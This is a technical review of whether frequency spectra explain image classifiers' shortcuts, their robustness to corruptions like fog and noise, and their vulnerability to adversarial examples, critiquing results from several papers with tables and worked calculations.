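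The same network recognised 80% of Siamese cats from their top 5% of frequencies, as it did with zebras, but it assigned only 3.6% of the other images to the Siamese cat class. Wang and colleagues do not count this as a shortcut, because the cat frequencies distinguish their class better than the zebra frequencies do.

Some results look more like a default class, which the network predicts when most frequencies are removed, than a shortcut. VGG16 recognised 76% of oxen from the top 1% of ox frequencies, with a false-positive rate of 36%, and Wang and colleagues call this a shortcut. But it recognised only 22% from the top 5% and 10% from the top 10%, although both sets include the top 1%. If the network had learned to identify oxen by those few frequencies, adding the next most important ones should not have reduced recognition so much. The zebra result is more stable, with the true-positive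 rate rising from 38% to 80% to 90% as more frequencies were included. Repeating the test with random sets that contain the same number of frequencies at each distance from the centre of the spectrum would reveal any default class.

### Larger networks and augmentation

The table gives the true-positive rate, then the false-positive rate, for three classes when each network received only its own top 5% of frequencies. AutoAugment applies automatically chosen combinations of distortions to the training images, AugMix blends several distorted copies of an image, and stylisation replaces an image's textures with those of paintings.

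| Network | Zebra | Container ship | Siamese cat |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 80% / 11.8% | 54% / 18.9% | 80% / 3.6% |
| ResNet-18 with AutoAugment | 26% / 0.9% | 18% / 6.2% | 22% / 0.7% |
| ResNet-18 with AugMix | 16% / 0.7% | 88% / 24.4% | 34% / 2.7% |
| ResNet-18 with stylisation | 6% / 0.2% | 6% / 6.2% | 98% / 54.7% |
| ResNet-50 | 16% / 4.9% | 70% / 22.9% | 42% / 4.0% |
| VGG16 | 6% / 5.3% | 70% / 42.0% | 66% / 4.4% |

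The larger ResNet-50 mostly avoided the zebra shortcut, but it had a stronger one for container ships, with a rate of 54%, and another for airliners, with a rate of 22%. Wang and colleagues conclude that greater capacity does not necessarily prevent shortcuts.

AutoAugment weakened both of the plain ResNet-18's shortcuts, but accuracy on unfiltered images fell from 92% to 86%. AugMix removed the zebra shortcut but strengthened the ship shortcut. Stylisation removed both but created one for Siamese cats, which suggests that a shortcut can consist of shape or colour as well as texture. A network that can no longer use texture may rely on another simple cue instead.

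*Towards Combating Frequency Simplicity-biased Learning for Domain Generalization* (He, Hu and colleagues, 2024) cites Wang and colleagues' work as showing that AugMix and style augmentation lead networks to learn more frequency shortcuts, so the apparent gains in generalisation are partly illusory. Wang and colleagues' figures only partly support this. Averaged over all ten classes, the true- and false-positive rates were 29% and 4% without augmentation, 24% and 5% with AugMix, 25% and 9% with stylisation, and 7% and 1% with AutoAugment.

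Wang and colleagues also trained a vision transformer, ViT-B, on ImageNet-10 and tested it with the frequency maps of the stylised ResNet-18. It recognised 82% of Siamese cats and 92% of container ships, with false-positive rates of 22% and 25%. They conclude that shortcuts come from the data and transfer between architectures.

The result for cats fits that conclusion, but the result for ships does not, because the stylised ResNet-18 recognised only 6% of ships from the same frequencies and so had no ship shortcut to transfer. The transformer beat the ResNet-18 on eight of the ten classes, even though the maps came from the ResNet-18's own loss. Evidently the maps preserve much general information about the classes, and the transformer uses it better.

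### Drawings, toys and sculptures

A shortcut should help a network classify new images that share its pattern and hurt on images that lack it. To test this, Wang and colleagues collected ImageNet-SCT, which has ten classes with 70 images each, in seven styles such as cartoon, sketch, sculpture and toy. Each class corresponds to one in ImageNet-10, whose label counts as the correct answer. Horses stand in for zebras because they have a similar shape but no stripes. Fishing vessels stand in for container ships and tabby cats for Siamese cats, and the shortcut's pattern should still be present in both.

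The plain ResNet-18 averaged 37% on these images. It labelled only 2 of the 70 horses as zebras, and none of the six networks labelled more than 6% of them as zebras. Wang and colleagues attribute these low rates to reliance on stripes. But stripes distinguish a zebra from a horse, so even a network that could identify zebras perfectly might not label a horse as one, and the networks could also label a brown animal with hooves as "ox". The two networks that recognised the fewest zebras from their top frequencies, the stylised ResNet-18 and VGG16, did no better on horses than the plain ResNet-18. Pictures of zebras with the stripes blurred out would be a fairer test.

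An example in the other direction is more convincing, although it is a single selected picture. One of the networks classified a picture of a person in zebra-patterned clothes as a zebra with high confidence. The stripes were present without the animal, and few people would make the same mistake.

Wang and colleagues also report above-average accuracy on fishing vessels and tabby cats, and warn that a shortcut can make a network appear to generalise when the new images share the shortcut's pattern. Accuracy on fishing vessels was above average in five of the six networks. But the stylised ResNet-18 did best, at 64%, although it had no ship shortcut, and the AugMix network reached 41% with one of the strongest ship shortcuts. Accuracy on tabby cats, however, was clearly below average in five networks and close to average in the stylised one.

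Filtering the new images weakens the case further. When the plain ResNet-18 was given only its container-ship frequencies, it labelled 21% of the fishing vessels as ships, but also 34% of everything else. Those frequencies therefore did not help it tell boats from other objects in these styles. The illusion Wang and colleagues describe is possible, but this experiment does not show that it occurs.

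### Searching all of ImageNet

Testing frequencies one by one is slow. An image of 224 by 224 pixels has 50,176 coefficients, so with 50 test images for each of 1,000 classes, the search would need about 2.5 billion runs of the network. *Do ImageNet-trained models learn shortcuts?* (Wang, Veldhuis and Strisciuglio, 2025) instead uses a hierarchical search, which narrows down from large groups of frequencies to smaller ones. If the groups were blocks of 16 by 16 coefficients, for example, the search would start with only 196 groups and could then drop the unpromising ones. Testing groups can also reveal frequencies that matter only together, which removing one frequency at a time misses.

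This method revealed shortcuts in both convolutional networks and transformers trained on the full ImageNet. A class counts as having a shortcut when its true-positive rate on filtered images exceeds a threshold, so the number of such classes depends on the threshold. Because the criterion no longer uses the false-positive rate, the count includes classes whose frequencies distinguish them well from others, such as the Siamese cat, as well as any class that the network predicts by default.

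These shortcuts mostly corresponded to textures, so networks could do well with them on new images that largely preserve texture, such as the recently collected photographs of ImageNet-v2. A zebra in a new photograph still has its stripes at the usual scale, so high accuracy on such photographs cannot show whether a network has learned anything else about zebras. Wang et al. report that the shortcuts hindered generalisation to renditions, such as drawings and other artworks, where the usual texture is missing. They recommend that future benchmarks explicitly account for shortcuts.

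This is more plausible evidence than the ten-class test because it covers many more classes and keeps their labels the same. Drawings are harder than photographs for nearly every class, so lower accuracy on them does not by itself implicate shortcuts. A more informative test compares classes that were equally easy in photographs, some with a shortcut and some without.

### Is a sufficient set always spurious?

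In a 224 by 224 photograph that follows the power law, the lowest 5% of the frequencies contain about 70% of the variation. When Yin and colleagues retrained their ImageNet network on the lowest 4%, it lost only about five points of accuracy. The Siamese-cat map consisted largely of low frequencies, so it may well preserve the cat's shape and colouring. Recognising a class from 5% of its frequencies is therefore weak evidence of a shortcut unless one also knows what the filtered images still show.

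Even a pure texture can be a real property of the object. Stripes reliably identify zebras among the ten classes of ImageNet-10, so training doesn't require a network to learn more. The same rule would fail if the dataset also contained striped shirts. Whether a cue is spurious depends on the images the network is later used to classify, so it can't be determined from the cue's spectrum. A difference in image processing between two classes is more clearly spurious, because it has nothing to do with the objects.

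A sufficient set of frequencies is also harmless if the network can classify the images without it. Removing the top 5% of zebra frequencies and keeping the other 95% would test this. If the network still recognised the zebras, it would have to be using other cues as well, and it might also recognise a drawing of a zebra without the usual texture.

Şirin, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Low-Frequency Shortcuts in Texture-Driven Visual Learning*, study images in which fine pattern matters more than outline, such as tissue samples, fabrics and types of ground. They propose a stricter criterion, under which reliance on low frequencies is a shortcut only if it is strongly skewed towards a few components and if accuracy on ordinary test images improves after they remove those components and retrain the model.

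Tissue, fabric and ground images all met this criterion. On images of bowel tissue, removing the components raised a ResNet-50's accuracy from 84% to 88%. Şirin and colleagues attribute these components to background effects such as shading and the camera. When they trained networks on objects photographed against some backgrounds and tested them on others, removing low frequencies raised accuracy by up to 8%. Galaxy and satellite images did not meet the criterion. Networks also relied heavily on a few low frequencies in these images, but removing them lowered accuracy by about 1%, so those frequencies were useful.

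The criterion usefully tests whether a network would do better without the cue, but an improvement does not necessarily mean that the cue was false. Removing components cannot add information, so the improvement must come from training. Şirin and colleagues also rescale the remaining components to a standard range. In the linear model described earlier, weak high frequencies are slow to learn. Removing the strongest waves and amplifying the rest would help the network learn these frequencies faster, even if the removed waves were genuine evidence of the label.

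Another approach is to make a suspected shortcut useless during training. *DFM-X* filters images of one class with the frequency map of another and keeps their original labels. If pictures of trucks and ships contain only a frog's dominant frequencies, the presence of those frequencies no longer indicates a frog. When 30% to 70% of the CIFAR-10 training images were filtered this way, a ResNet-18's accuracy on ordinary test images stayed between 92.1% and 92.3%, compared with 92.2% before, so the network apparently lost nothing it needed. Training with random maps of the same size would show whether the choice of frequencies matters, or whether a network tolerates almost any such filter once it has seen enough filtered images.

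## Do spectra explain robustness to noise, blur and fog?

If a classifier relies on particular frequencies, it should make more errors when a corruption damages those frequencies. Yin and colleagues tested this idea in 2019. The idea explained fairly well why training on noisy images helps against some corruptions and hurts against others, but it failed when they used it to try to make a network robust to fog. Researchers have since found networks that are sensitive to the same frequencies but differ greatly in their robustness to fog.

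### Fourier heat maps

A Fourier heat map plots a trained model's errors when a single wave disturbs its inputs. Yin and colleagues make one as follows:

1. Choose a frequency $(i,j)$ and draw an image $U_{i,j}$ of one wave at that frequency, scaled so that the squares of its pixel values add up to 1.
2. Multiply the wave by a fixed size $v$ and by a random sign $r$, which is $+1$ or $-1$, and add it to a test image $X$. The disturbed image is $X + r\,v\,U_{i,j}$. Colour images get a separate disturbance in each channel.
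3. Do this for many test images and record the model's error.
4. Repeat for every frequency, and plot the errors on a grid with the lowest frequency in the middle.

For CIFAR-10 they set $v$ to 4 and used 1,000 test images. Pixel values run from 0 to 1, so this wave typically changes a pixel by $4/32 = 0.125$, which is easy to see. A network with ordinary training made many errors at all frequencies except the lowest. They trained a second network on images with added Gaussian noise, which changes every pixel by a random amount from a bell curve whose standard deviation varied between 0 and 0.1. This network made far fewer errors at high frequencies but slightly more at the lowest ones. The heat maps for ImageNet showed the same pattern.

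A wave of fixed size is much more unusual at a high frequency than at a low one. In an orthonormal transform, the wave adds about 2.8 to the size of a Fourier coefficient. Under the power law, a typical coefficient of a CIFAR-10 image is about 1.6 in the lowest octave and 0.15 in the highest. The wave is less than twice as strong as the usual content at low frequencies, but almost 20 times as strong at high ones. So, as with critical-band masking, high error at a frequency does not show that the network gets useful information from that frequency.

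### The high-frequency share of a corruption

To compare corruptions, Yin and colleagues subtract the original image $X$ from its corrupted version $C(X)$ and calculate how much of the difference is high-frequency:

$$\frac{\lVert H(C(X)-X)\rVert^2}{\lVert C(X)-X\rVert^2}.$$

$H$ is a high-pass filter that keeps a 27 by 27 square of coefficients around the highest frequency. The result is averaged over all test images and severities.

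White noise has the same expected power at every frequency, so the filter keeps on average about 71% of its power, the same as the fraction of coefficients it keeps ($27^2/32^2 = 729/1024$). The same filter keeps about 27% of the variation in a photograph that follows the power law.

Because the filter is square, it removes every wave that completes two cycles or fewer in either direction. It therefore treats even fine vertical stripes as low-frequency, since they do not vary from top to bottom.

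The measure can also be misleading for contrast. Lowering the contrast multiplies each pixel's distance from the mean brightness by a constant, so the spectrum of the difference $C(X)-X$ has the same shape as the photograph's, apart from the mean. Lower contrast therefore counts as a low-frequency corruption under this measure, even though it weakens every frequency by the same proportion.

### The trade-off on CIFAR-10-C

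CIFAR-10-C consists of the CIFAR-10 test images corrupted in 15 ways, each at five severities. This table gives the accuracy that Yin and colleagues measured for four networks, averaged over the severities. The third network had a low-pass filter permanently attached to its input.

| Test images | Ordinary training | Gaussian noise | Low-pass filter | AutoAugment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncorrupted | 96% | 94% | 92% | 97% |
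| Impulse noise | 54% | 83% | 60% | 86% |
| Shot noise | 68% | 92% | 74% | 78% |
| Glass blur | 57% | 80% | 88% | 76% |
| Motion blur | 81% | 77% | 86% | 85% |
| Pixelation | 73% | 90% | 92% | 71% |
| Fog | 90% | 72% | 82% | 95% |
| Low contrast | 82% | 57% | 69% | 95% |
| Average of all 15 corruptions | 77% | 83% | 83% | 86% |

Training with Gaussian noise raised accuracy on impulse noise from 54% to 83%, but lowered accuracy on fog from 90% to 72% and on low contrast from 82% to 57%. Yin and colleagues conclude that training with noise leads a network to ignore high frequencies and depend more on low ones, which makes it more vulnerable to low-frequency corruptions. The low-pass network never received the highest frequencies, and it showed the same trade-off without training on noise, which supports this conclusion.

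The trade-off also appeared on ImageNet-C, a set of corrupted ImageNet images. Training with Gaussian noise raised accuracy on impulse noise from 42% to 68% but lowered it on fog from 57% to 47%. The mild high-pass filter described earlier raised accuracy on fog to 65%. On CIFAR-10-C, however, a similar filter lowered accuracy on fog from 90% to 88%.

Motion blur fits the explanation less well. Blur removes fine detail, so it should not hurt a network that ignores such detail. The low-pass network did improve on motion blur, but the network trained with noise got worse.

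One possible reason is that a network trained on noisy images learns to ignore faint variation rather than high frequencies as such. This would also explain the poor results on low contrast. If contrast falls to a fifth of its original level, a typical coefficient in the highest octave shrinks from 0.15 to 0.03. The training noise typically changes each coefficient by about 0.05, so a network that has learned to ignore changes of that size may also ignore the weakened detail.

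### AutoAugment

AutoAugment, an automatically chosen mixture of distortions, largely avoided the trade-off, although its designers had tuned it for accuracy on ordinary images rather than robustness. Yin and colleagues removed its brightness and contrast adjustments because CIFAR-10-C includes those corruptions. The reduced version still averaged 86% accuracy on CIFAR-10-C, compared with 77% for ordinary training, and improved accuracy on every corruption except pixelation. Its 95% accuracy on low-contrast images may be partly due to its other operations, such as equalising an image's brightness levels.

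Another common score, the mean corruption error, separates the methods more sharply. It is the average ratio of a network's error on each corruption to the ordinary network's error, as a percentage, so the ordinary network scores 100. AutoAugment scored 64. Training with Gaussian noise scored 98, barely better than ordinary training, even though its average accuracy was about six points higher. It cut the error on impulse noise to 37% of the ordinary network's, but nearly tripled the error on fog, which had been low.

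Training with AutoAugment gave an average accuracy of 59% on 12 of the ImageNet-C corruptions, compared with 51% for ordinary training and 57% for training with Gaussian noise. Its heat map also had the largest area of low error around the centre. Yin and colleagues take these results as evidence for training on more varied distortions, though they note that AutoAugment made the network less robust at some frequencies. But AutoAugment's distortions change far more than the spectrum, so its success doesn't show that frequency explains the robustness.

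They also trained networks on all but one of the corruptions they could implement, then tested them on the one left out. Accuracy rose from 82% to 90% on low contrast and from 57% to 85% on glass blur, but only from 90.0% to 90.6% on fog.

### Training on noise with the spectrum of fog

If a corruption's effect depended only on its frequencies, noise with the same spectrum as fog should prepare a network for fog. Yin and colleagues made such noise by adding up waves,

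$$\sum_{i,j} z_{i,j}\, U_{i,j},$$

and drawing each strength $z_{i,j}$ independently from a bell curve around zero. They chose the width of each curve to match the typical strength of the fog corruption at that frequency. They then trained a network on images with this noise and tested it on fog:

| Fog severity | Ordinary training | Training on fog noise | Loss (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 96% | 91% | 5 |
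| 2 | 95% | 87% | 8 |
| 3 | 94% | 81% | 13 |
| 4 | 91% | 72% | 19 |
| 5 | 74% | 46% | 28 |

The training made the network more robust to single low-frequency waves, as intended, but the network did worse on fog at every severity. The spectral explanation therefore predicted the wrong direction of the effect. Training on such noise may reduce performance in general, which would explain part of the loss, but it gave no visible protection against fog to offset this.

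The matched spectrum leaves out how fog relates to the picture behind it. Fog lightens dark areas more than light ones, which reduces contrast. If a white haze moves every pixel halfway towards a value of 1, a dark pixel of 0.2 becomes 0.6 and a light pixel of 0.8 becomes 0.9, so the difference between them shrinks from 0.6 to 0.3. These changes of $+0.4$ and $+0.1$ have the same power spectrum as changes of $-0.4$ and $-0.1$, which would increase the difference to 0.9 (before clipping to the allowed range). Fog noise is as likely to produce one as the other. Training on this noise adds random dark and light patches to the pictures, but it does not teach a network to recognise objects whose contrast consistently falls. The independent strengths also give the noise random phases, so it need not have the shapes of real haze.

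Yin and colleagues offer a different explanation. Photographs have most of their energy at low frequencies, so a network can do without high frequencies with little loss of accuracy but cannot easily do without low ones. When they filtered ImageNet images, accuracy fell much faster when they removed low frequencies than when they removed high ones.

Their explanation can explain the general loss of accuracy from training on fog noise, but not why a network that is more robust to low-frequency waves is less robust to fog. The loss of contrast seems a more likely reason, and accuracy on fog and on low contrast mostly rose and fell together across their networks. One could test this by taking the change that fog makes to one image and adding it to another. The average spectrum of the changes would stay the same, but the changes would no longer follow the light and dark areas of the image. If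 training on these mismatched changes helped much less than training on fog itself, the spectrum could not be the reason for the difference.

### Importance scores for frequency bands

A newer method measures how much a network uses each part of the spectrum, to test whether this predicts the network's robustness. Luo and two co-authors first published it in *Interpreting Global Perturbation Robustness of Image Models using Axiomatic Spectral Importance Decomposition* (2024), and Luo also describes it in a doctoral thesis, *Principles of Lipschitz continuity in neural networks* (2025).

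The argument rests on the ratio of an image's power to a disturbance's power at each frequency. For example, white noise might have 10% of the energy of a photograph's variation. In a 32 by 32 image that follows the power law, the photograph is then nearly 400 times as strong as the noise in the lowest octave but only about 4 times as strong in the highest. Luo therefore calls low-frequency features robust and expects networks that use them more to be more robust. The argument applies to noise but not to loss of contrast, which weakens every frequency by the same proportion.

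To measure importance, Luo divides the spectrum into $M = 8$ bands and filters the test images in all $2^8 = 256$ possible ways, keeping some bands and setting the others to zero. For each set of bands $T$, the value $v(T)$ is the average log-probability that the network gives to the correct label, minus its average when no band is present. The importance of band $i$ is its Shapley value, a concept from game theory for dividing a joint gain among players:

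$$\psi_i = \sum_{T \not\ni i} \frac{1}{M\binom{M-1}{|T|}}\Bigl(v(T \cup \{i\}) - v(T)\Bigr).$$

This is the average gain from adding the band, over every possible order of adding all the bands. Suppose there are only two bands, and the low one alone has a value of 3, the high one alone 1, and both together 5. The low band adds 3 if it comes first and $5 - 1 = 4$ if it comes second, so its importance is 3.5. The high band's importance is 1.5, and the two scores add up to 5. Unlike removing one frequency at a time, this method assigns importance to bands that are useful only in combination.

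Luo then rescales the eight scores and combines them into one number, with weights of 1, 0.75, 0.75² and so on from the lowest band to the highest. Across a range of ImageNet networks, this number correlated with mean corruption error on ImageNet-C and with changes in the networks' predictions under white noise and blur. Three vision transformers (ViT, Swin and MaxViT) had similar importance scores and were more robust than most convolutional networks, although the convolutional EfficientNet was about as robust.

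The correlation is weaker evidence than it appears. *Interpreting Global Perturbation Robustness of Image Models using Axiomatic Spectral Importance Decomposition* states that the weight of 0.75 gave the best correlation with robustness, so the agreement is partly a result of that choice. Because the formula takes an absolute value, a preference for high frequencies can also raise the score. By my calculation from the published formula, a network using only the lowest band would score 0.52, one using only the highest band 0.30, and one using all bands equally 0.

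The individual corruption tests covered noise and blur, which suit the spectral explanation best. Fog and contrast were included only in the ImageNet-C average. Luo acknowledges that the spectrum reflects only one aspect of robustness, and that dividing it into eight bands is coarse. Each extra band would double the number of filtered versions to test.

### Training for particular frequencies

Krishnamachari and colleagues, whose training penalty discourages sensitivity to chosen frequencies, tested the link more directly. They trained ResNet-50 networks on 25 ImageNet classes, using penalties that left a network mainly sensitive to low, middle or high frequencies, or that spread its sensitivity across all of them. They tested the networks on corruptions of severity 2. The weak penalty in this table has half the weight of the strong one:

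| Training | Uncorrupted | Defocus blur | Fog | Low contrast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 84.6% | 59.2% | 44.6% | 40.9% |
| Low frequencies, strong penalty | 83.8% | 71.5% | 46.7% | 46.6% |
| High frequencies, weak penalty | 87.3% | 60.4% | 51.1% | 49.8% |
| High frequencies, strong penalty | 86.9% | 56.3% | 41.8% | 38.1% |
| All frequencies, weak penalty | 88.5% | 65.8% | 59.7% | 53.0% |
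| All frequencies, strong penalty | 85.5% | 62.3% | 40.5% | 42.4% |
| Gaussian noise | 84.8% | 38.8% | 35.0% | 27.1% |
| Adversarial training | 81.8% | 58.4% | 13.7% | 18.5% |

The network that relied on low frequencies gained 12 points on defocus blur, as one would expect, because blur removed little of the information it used.

The results for fog are much harder to explain by frequency. According to the trade-off, a network that relies on low frequencies should do worse on fog and low contrast, but the network with the low-frequency penalty did slightly better on both. Adversarial training also makes networks most sensitive to low frequencies, yet the adversarially trained network scored only 13.7% on fog, 33 points below the network with the penalty. Sensitivity to low frequencies alone therefore cannot determine how well a network classifies foggy images.

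The strength of the penalty mattered about as much as the frequencies it targeted. Spreading sensitivity over all frequencies gave the best result on fog when the penalty was weak, but a worse result than ordinary training when it was strong. Krishnamachari and colleagues conclude that weather and digital corruptions call for sensitivity to a broad range of frequencies, but the strong penalty was also meant to encourage this.

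Training with Gaussian noise lowered accuracy on defocus blur by 20 points here, but raised it from 50% to 53% in Yin and colleagues' ImageNet experiment, which used stronger noise.

### Large pretrained models

Corruption benchmarks have become harder to interpret because many current models learn from enormous collections of web images. Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) point out in *LAION-C* that these collections contain blurred, noisy and heavily compressed pictures. A model that does well on ImageNet-C may have learned from similarly corrupted images, in which case its score is weak evidence of how it would handle an unfamiliar corruption or which frequencies it prefers.

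They therefore designed six artificial distortions that rarely occur on the web. One rebuilds the picture as a mosaic of smaller pictures, another covers it with stickers, and a third changes the brightness in a checkerboard pattern. They tested 58 vision models on 16 broad categories. Scores on ImageNet-C had levelled off, while scores on the new distortions still varied widely. The best models nevertheless matched or beat the best of 19 human participants. The spectrum describes some of these distortions poorly. For example, a mosaic tile may show a different object, so it can mislead a model by what it depicts as well as by the frequencies it adds.

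Familiarity with corruptions seems to help vision-language models too. *Response Wide Shut?* (2025) reports that they are fairly robust to many common corruptions, presumably because their training data contain them, but less robust to noise, blur and snow. *Edge Reliability Gap in Vision-Language Models* (2026) cites tests by Tu and colleagues of 84 CLIP models under ten corruptions, in which the design of the image encoder also strongly affected sensitivity to blur.

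A vision-language model's answer may stay the same when an image is corrupted because the model guessed it from the question, rather than because the model is robust to the corruption. *VLM-RobustBench* (2026) includes both visual and reasoning tasks partly to detect such guessing. *Diagnosing Corruption-Induced Reliability Failures in Vision-Language Models* (2025) warns that broad benchmarks can contain many questions whose answers hardly change under any corruption. It also discusses earlier findings that mild corruption sometimes improves accuracy, which a simple account of lost frequencies would not predict.

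The most explicit recent test of the spectral explanation comes from *Cross-Modal Attention Acts as a Frequency Filter*. For each question, the researchers computed the spectrum $W(\omega)$ of the model's attention map over the image. For each corruption, they computed the spectrum $\Delta F(\omega)$ of the change in the pixels. They predicted that the model's answer would shift most when the two overlap, as measured by

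$$S = \sum_{\omega} W(\omega)\,\Delta F(\omega).$$

They tested this on two Qwen3-VL models, using 500 photographs and 500 computer-generated scenes, with eight questions and 78 altered versions per image. The correlation between the overlap and the shift in the correct answer's log-probability ranged from 0.26 to 0.42, so the overlap accounted for 7% to 17% of the variation. Part of this correlation could reflect the size of the corruption, because a larger change in the pixels increases $S$ at any frequency. When they compared different questions about the same altered image, which removes that effect, the correlation was 0.15 to 0.38.

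The overlap also compares frequencies at different scales, because the highest band is measured in patches for the attention map but in pixels for the corruption.

High-frequency corruptions changed the models' answers least in three of the four combinations of model and image set. The researchers present this as a challenge to the belief that high-frequency noise is especially harmful. However, Yin and colleagues used waves of equal size throughout their heat maps, whereas ordinary corruptions can differ greatly in how much they change the pixels. Only about 4% of the corruptions in the newer test were mainly high-frequency, and these may have done less harm because they changed the pixels less.

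## Do spectra explain adversarial examples?

Spectra show at which frequencies an attacker can most easily fool a network, but they do not explain why small changes fool it. Adversarial perturbations often have far more high-frequency energy than photographs do, which has led some researchers to blame adversarial examples on high frequencies. However, this pattern varies with the dataset and the training method, and shifting a network's reliance from one frequency band to another has done little to make it robust.

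Most of the studies below compute perturbations with projected gradient descent (PGD). PGD changes the pixels in many small steps that each raise the network's loss, and keeps the total change within a limit $\epsilon$. For CIFAR-10, a common limit lets each pixel value change by at most 8/255 of the full range, which people hardly notice.

### The high-frequency account

Wang and colleagues found that their ResNet-18 could classify some CIFAR-10 images from high frequencies that people can barely see. They proposed that this ability makes networks easy to fool. If a prediction relies on faint detail, changing that detail can change the prediction while the picture looks the same to a person.

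In the earlier example, two classes differed in the sign of their coefficients, which had size 1 at frequency 1 and size 1/8 at frequency 8. An attacker has to change the frequency-1 coefficient by more than 1 to fool a network that uses only that frequency, but a change of just over 1/8 is enough to fool a network that uses only frequency 8. The second network is easier to fool because its cue is weak, and in photographs the weak cues are mostly at high frequencies. A network that relied on an equally weak low-frequency cue would be just as vulnerable.

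Wang and colleagues also state the account formally. Let $x_l$ be the low-frequency part of an image $x$, let $y$ be the correct label, and let $f$ be the network. They make two assumptions:

- **A1:** People perceive only $x_l$, while the network perceives both low and high frequencies. A person therefore gives $x$ and $x_l$ the same label, $y$.
- **A2:** For at least one image, the network gives $x$ and $x_l$ different labels, so $f(x) \neq f(x_l)$.

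Corollary 1 states that the network cannot classify such an image both accurately and robustly if $\epsilon > d(x, x_l)$, where $d$ is any measure of distance. The classification is accurate if $f(x) = y$, and robust if the network also gives the label $y$ to every image within a distance $\epsilon$ of $x$.

The paper omits the proof, which is short. The network gives $x$ and $x_l$ different labels, so at least one label is wrong. If the label of $x$ is wrong, the network is inaccurate. If the label of $x_l$ is wrong, the network is not robust, because $x_l$ is within the allowed distance.

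### What Corollary 1 leaves out

The proof is valid, but it assumes the attacker can remove all the high frequencies from the image. Wang and colleagues split their example images at a radius of 12. In a CIFAR-10 image that follows the power law, the frequencies beyond that radius hold about 12% of the variance. If the pixel values have a standard deviation of 0.25, removing those frequencies changes a typical pixel by about 22/255, almost three times the usual limit of 8/255, and changes some pixels by more. For a typical image, the corollary therefore does not cover the small perturbations that make adversarial examples surprising, though it could cover them for an unusually smooth image.

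The corollary also does not show that more accurate networks must, in general, be less robust. It concerns a single image, so a network that fails on one image in 10,000 satisfies it. The proof uses no property of frequencies, so it would still hold if $x_l$ were a slightly rotated copy of the image, or any other version that people would label the same way.

Wang and colleagues also tested the account by experiment. They noticed that adversarially trained networks have smoother filters in their first layer, meaning that neighbouring weights are more alike. A smooth filter responds less to high frequencies. They therefore smoothed the filters of an ordinary network by adding to each weight its eight neighbours, without any retraining. The table shows accuracy on CIFAR-10, with pixel values from 0 to 1:

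| Network | Ordinary images | PGD, limit 0.03 | PGD, limit 0.06 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 85.6% | 0.3% | 0.2% |
| Ordinary training, smoothed filters | 63.1% | 8.6% | 7.8% |
| Adversarial training | 70.7% | 40.3% | 13.8% |

Smoothing the filters reduced accuracy on ordinary images more than adversarial training did, and improved robustness much less. The comparison is a little unfair to smoothing, because the later layers had been trained with the original filters. Still, Wang and colleagues conclude that robust networks tend to have smooth filters, but that smooth filters do not always make a network robust.

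### Spectra of the perturbations

Yin and colleagues measured the perturbations directly by running PGD on every test image, subtracting the original from each image that fooled the network, and averaging the sizes of the Fourier coefficients of the differences. For a network with ordinary training, the perturbations were spread almost evenly over all frequencies. Like white noise, they are high-frequency only compared with photographs. For an adversarially trained network, the perturbations were concentrated at low frequencies, much like photographs.

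Yin and colleagues warn that these spectra depend on how the attacker constructs the perturbation. One source of distortion is the usual limit on how much each pixel can change, under which PGD takes only the sign of the gradient at each pixel. Maiya, Ehrlich and colleagues (2021) point out in *A Frequency Perspective of Adversarial Robustness* that this moves some low-frequency information into high frequencies. For example, taking the signs of a slow wave turns it into a square wave, which has about 19% of its energy at higher multiples of the original frequency.

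### Removing high frequencies

Yin and colleagues explain why low-pass filtering and similar defences fail against adversarial examples. Their Fourier heat maps showed that even waves nobody has optimised can mislead an ordinary network at almost any frequency, so an attacker who can no longer use high frequencies should easily find a perturbation at lower ones. Several researchers had proposed one such defence, JPEG compression, because it discards fine detail. Removing that detail would be effective if adversarial perturbations were purely high-frequency.

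Other work supports this prediction. According to Maiya and colleagues, Guo and colleagues developed low-frequency attacks in 2019, and Sharma and colleagues found that same year that such attacks often succeeded against adversarially defended networks. *A Spectral Perspective towards Understanding and Improving Adversarial Robustness* (2023) reports that perturbations of CIFAR images still greatly reduced accuracy after either a low-pass or a high-pass filter removed part of each perturbation.

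This also exposes a gap in Corollary 1. If a network has an ideal low-pass filter at its input, it gives $x$ and $x_l$ the same label for every image. Assumption A2 then fails, so the corollary doesn't apply, but the network can still be vulnerable to perturbations at frequencies the filter passes.

### Differences between datasets

Most of the early evidence for the high-frequency account came from CIFAR-10. Maiya and colleagues repeated the analysis on ImageNet and on TinyImageNet, a reduced version with 64-by-64-pixel images. They used the discrete cosine transform, which is related to the Fourier transform and used in JPEG, and measured how strongly each frequency of the perturbation affected the network's output.

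On CIFAR-10, high frequencies had the most influence on ordinary networks, and adversarial training shifted the influence towards low ones. On ImageNet and TinyImageNet, low to middle frequencies already had the most influence before adversarial training, which only concentrated it further. Maiya and colleagues conclude that adversarial examples depend on the dataset and are neither a high-frequency nor a low-frequency phenomenon.

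They then restricted the attacker to one frequency at a time. On CIFAR-10, high-frequency attacks were more successful against ordinary networks, and low-frequency attacks were more successful against adversarially trained ones. This reversal did not occur on the larger datasets, where adversarial training improved robustness at all frequencies.

A third experiment removed frequencies during training. When each training image lost a random 90% of the frequencies in the lowest quarter of the range, accuracy on ordinary images fell by about 2% on CIFAR-10, 10% on TinyImageNet and 35% on ImageNet. Removing most of the highest quarter had little or no effect except on CIFAR-10. The datasets therefore differ in which frequencies a network needs, as well as which ones an attacker can exploit.

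Part of the difference may come from image size. Maiya and colleagues number their frequencies as JPEG does, within blocks of 8 by 8 pixels. The lowest frequency above zero completes half a cycle per block, which is 2 cycles across a CIFAR-10 image but 14 across an image 224 pixels wide. The same "low" frequency can therefore correspond to the outline of a whole animal in CIFAR-10 and the edge of its ear in the larger image. But Maiya and colleagues report similar behaviour at other image sizes, so image size is probably not the whole explanation.

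Maiya and colleagues also trained networks on perturbations restricted to a single frequency. These networks resisted attacks at the frequency used in training, including when that frequency was low. This result agrees with that of Yin and colleagues, although Maiya and colleagues present it as a contradiction. Yin and colleagues found that training on fog noise protected a network against low-frequency waves and failed only against fog itself.

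Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues (2020) studied adversarial examples in terms of a classifier's margins, the smallest changes in given directions that alter its label. The survey *It Is All About Data* (2023) describes a finding that adversarial training greatly increases the margins against high-frequency perturbations but leaves networks more vulnerable to low-frequency ones. Maiya and colleagues' results suggest that this low-frequency vulnerability does not arise with every dataset, since adversarial training made their ImageNet networks more robust at low frequencies too.

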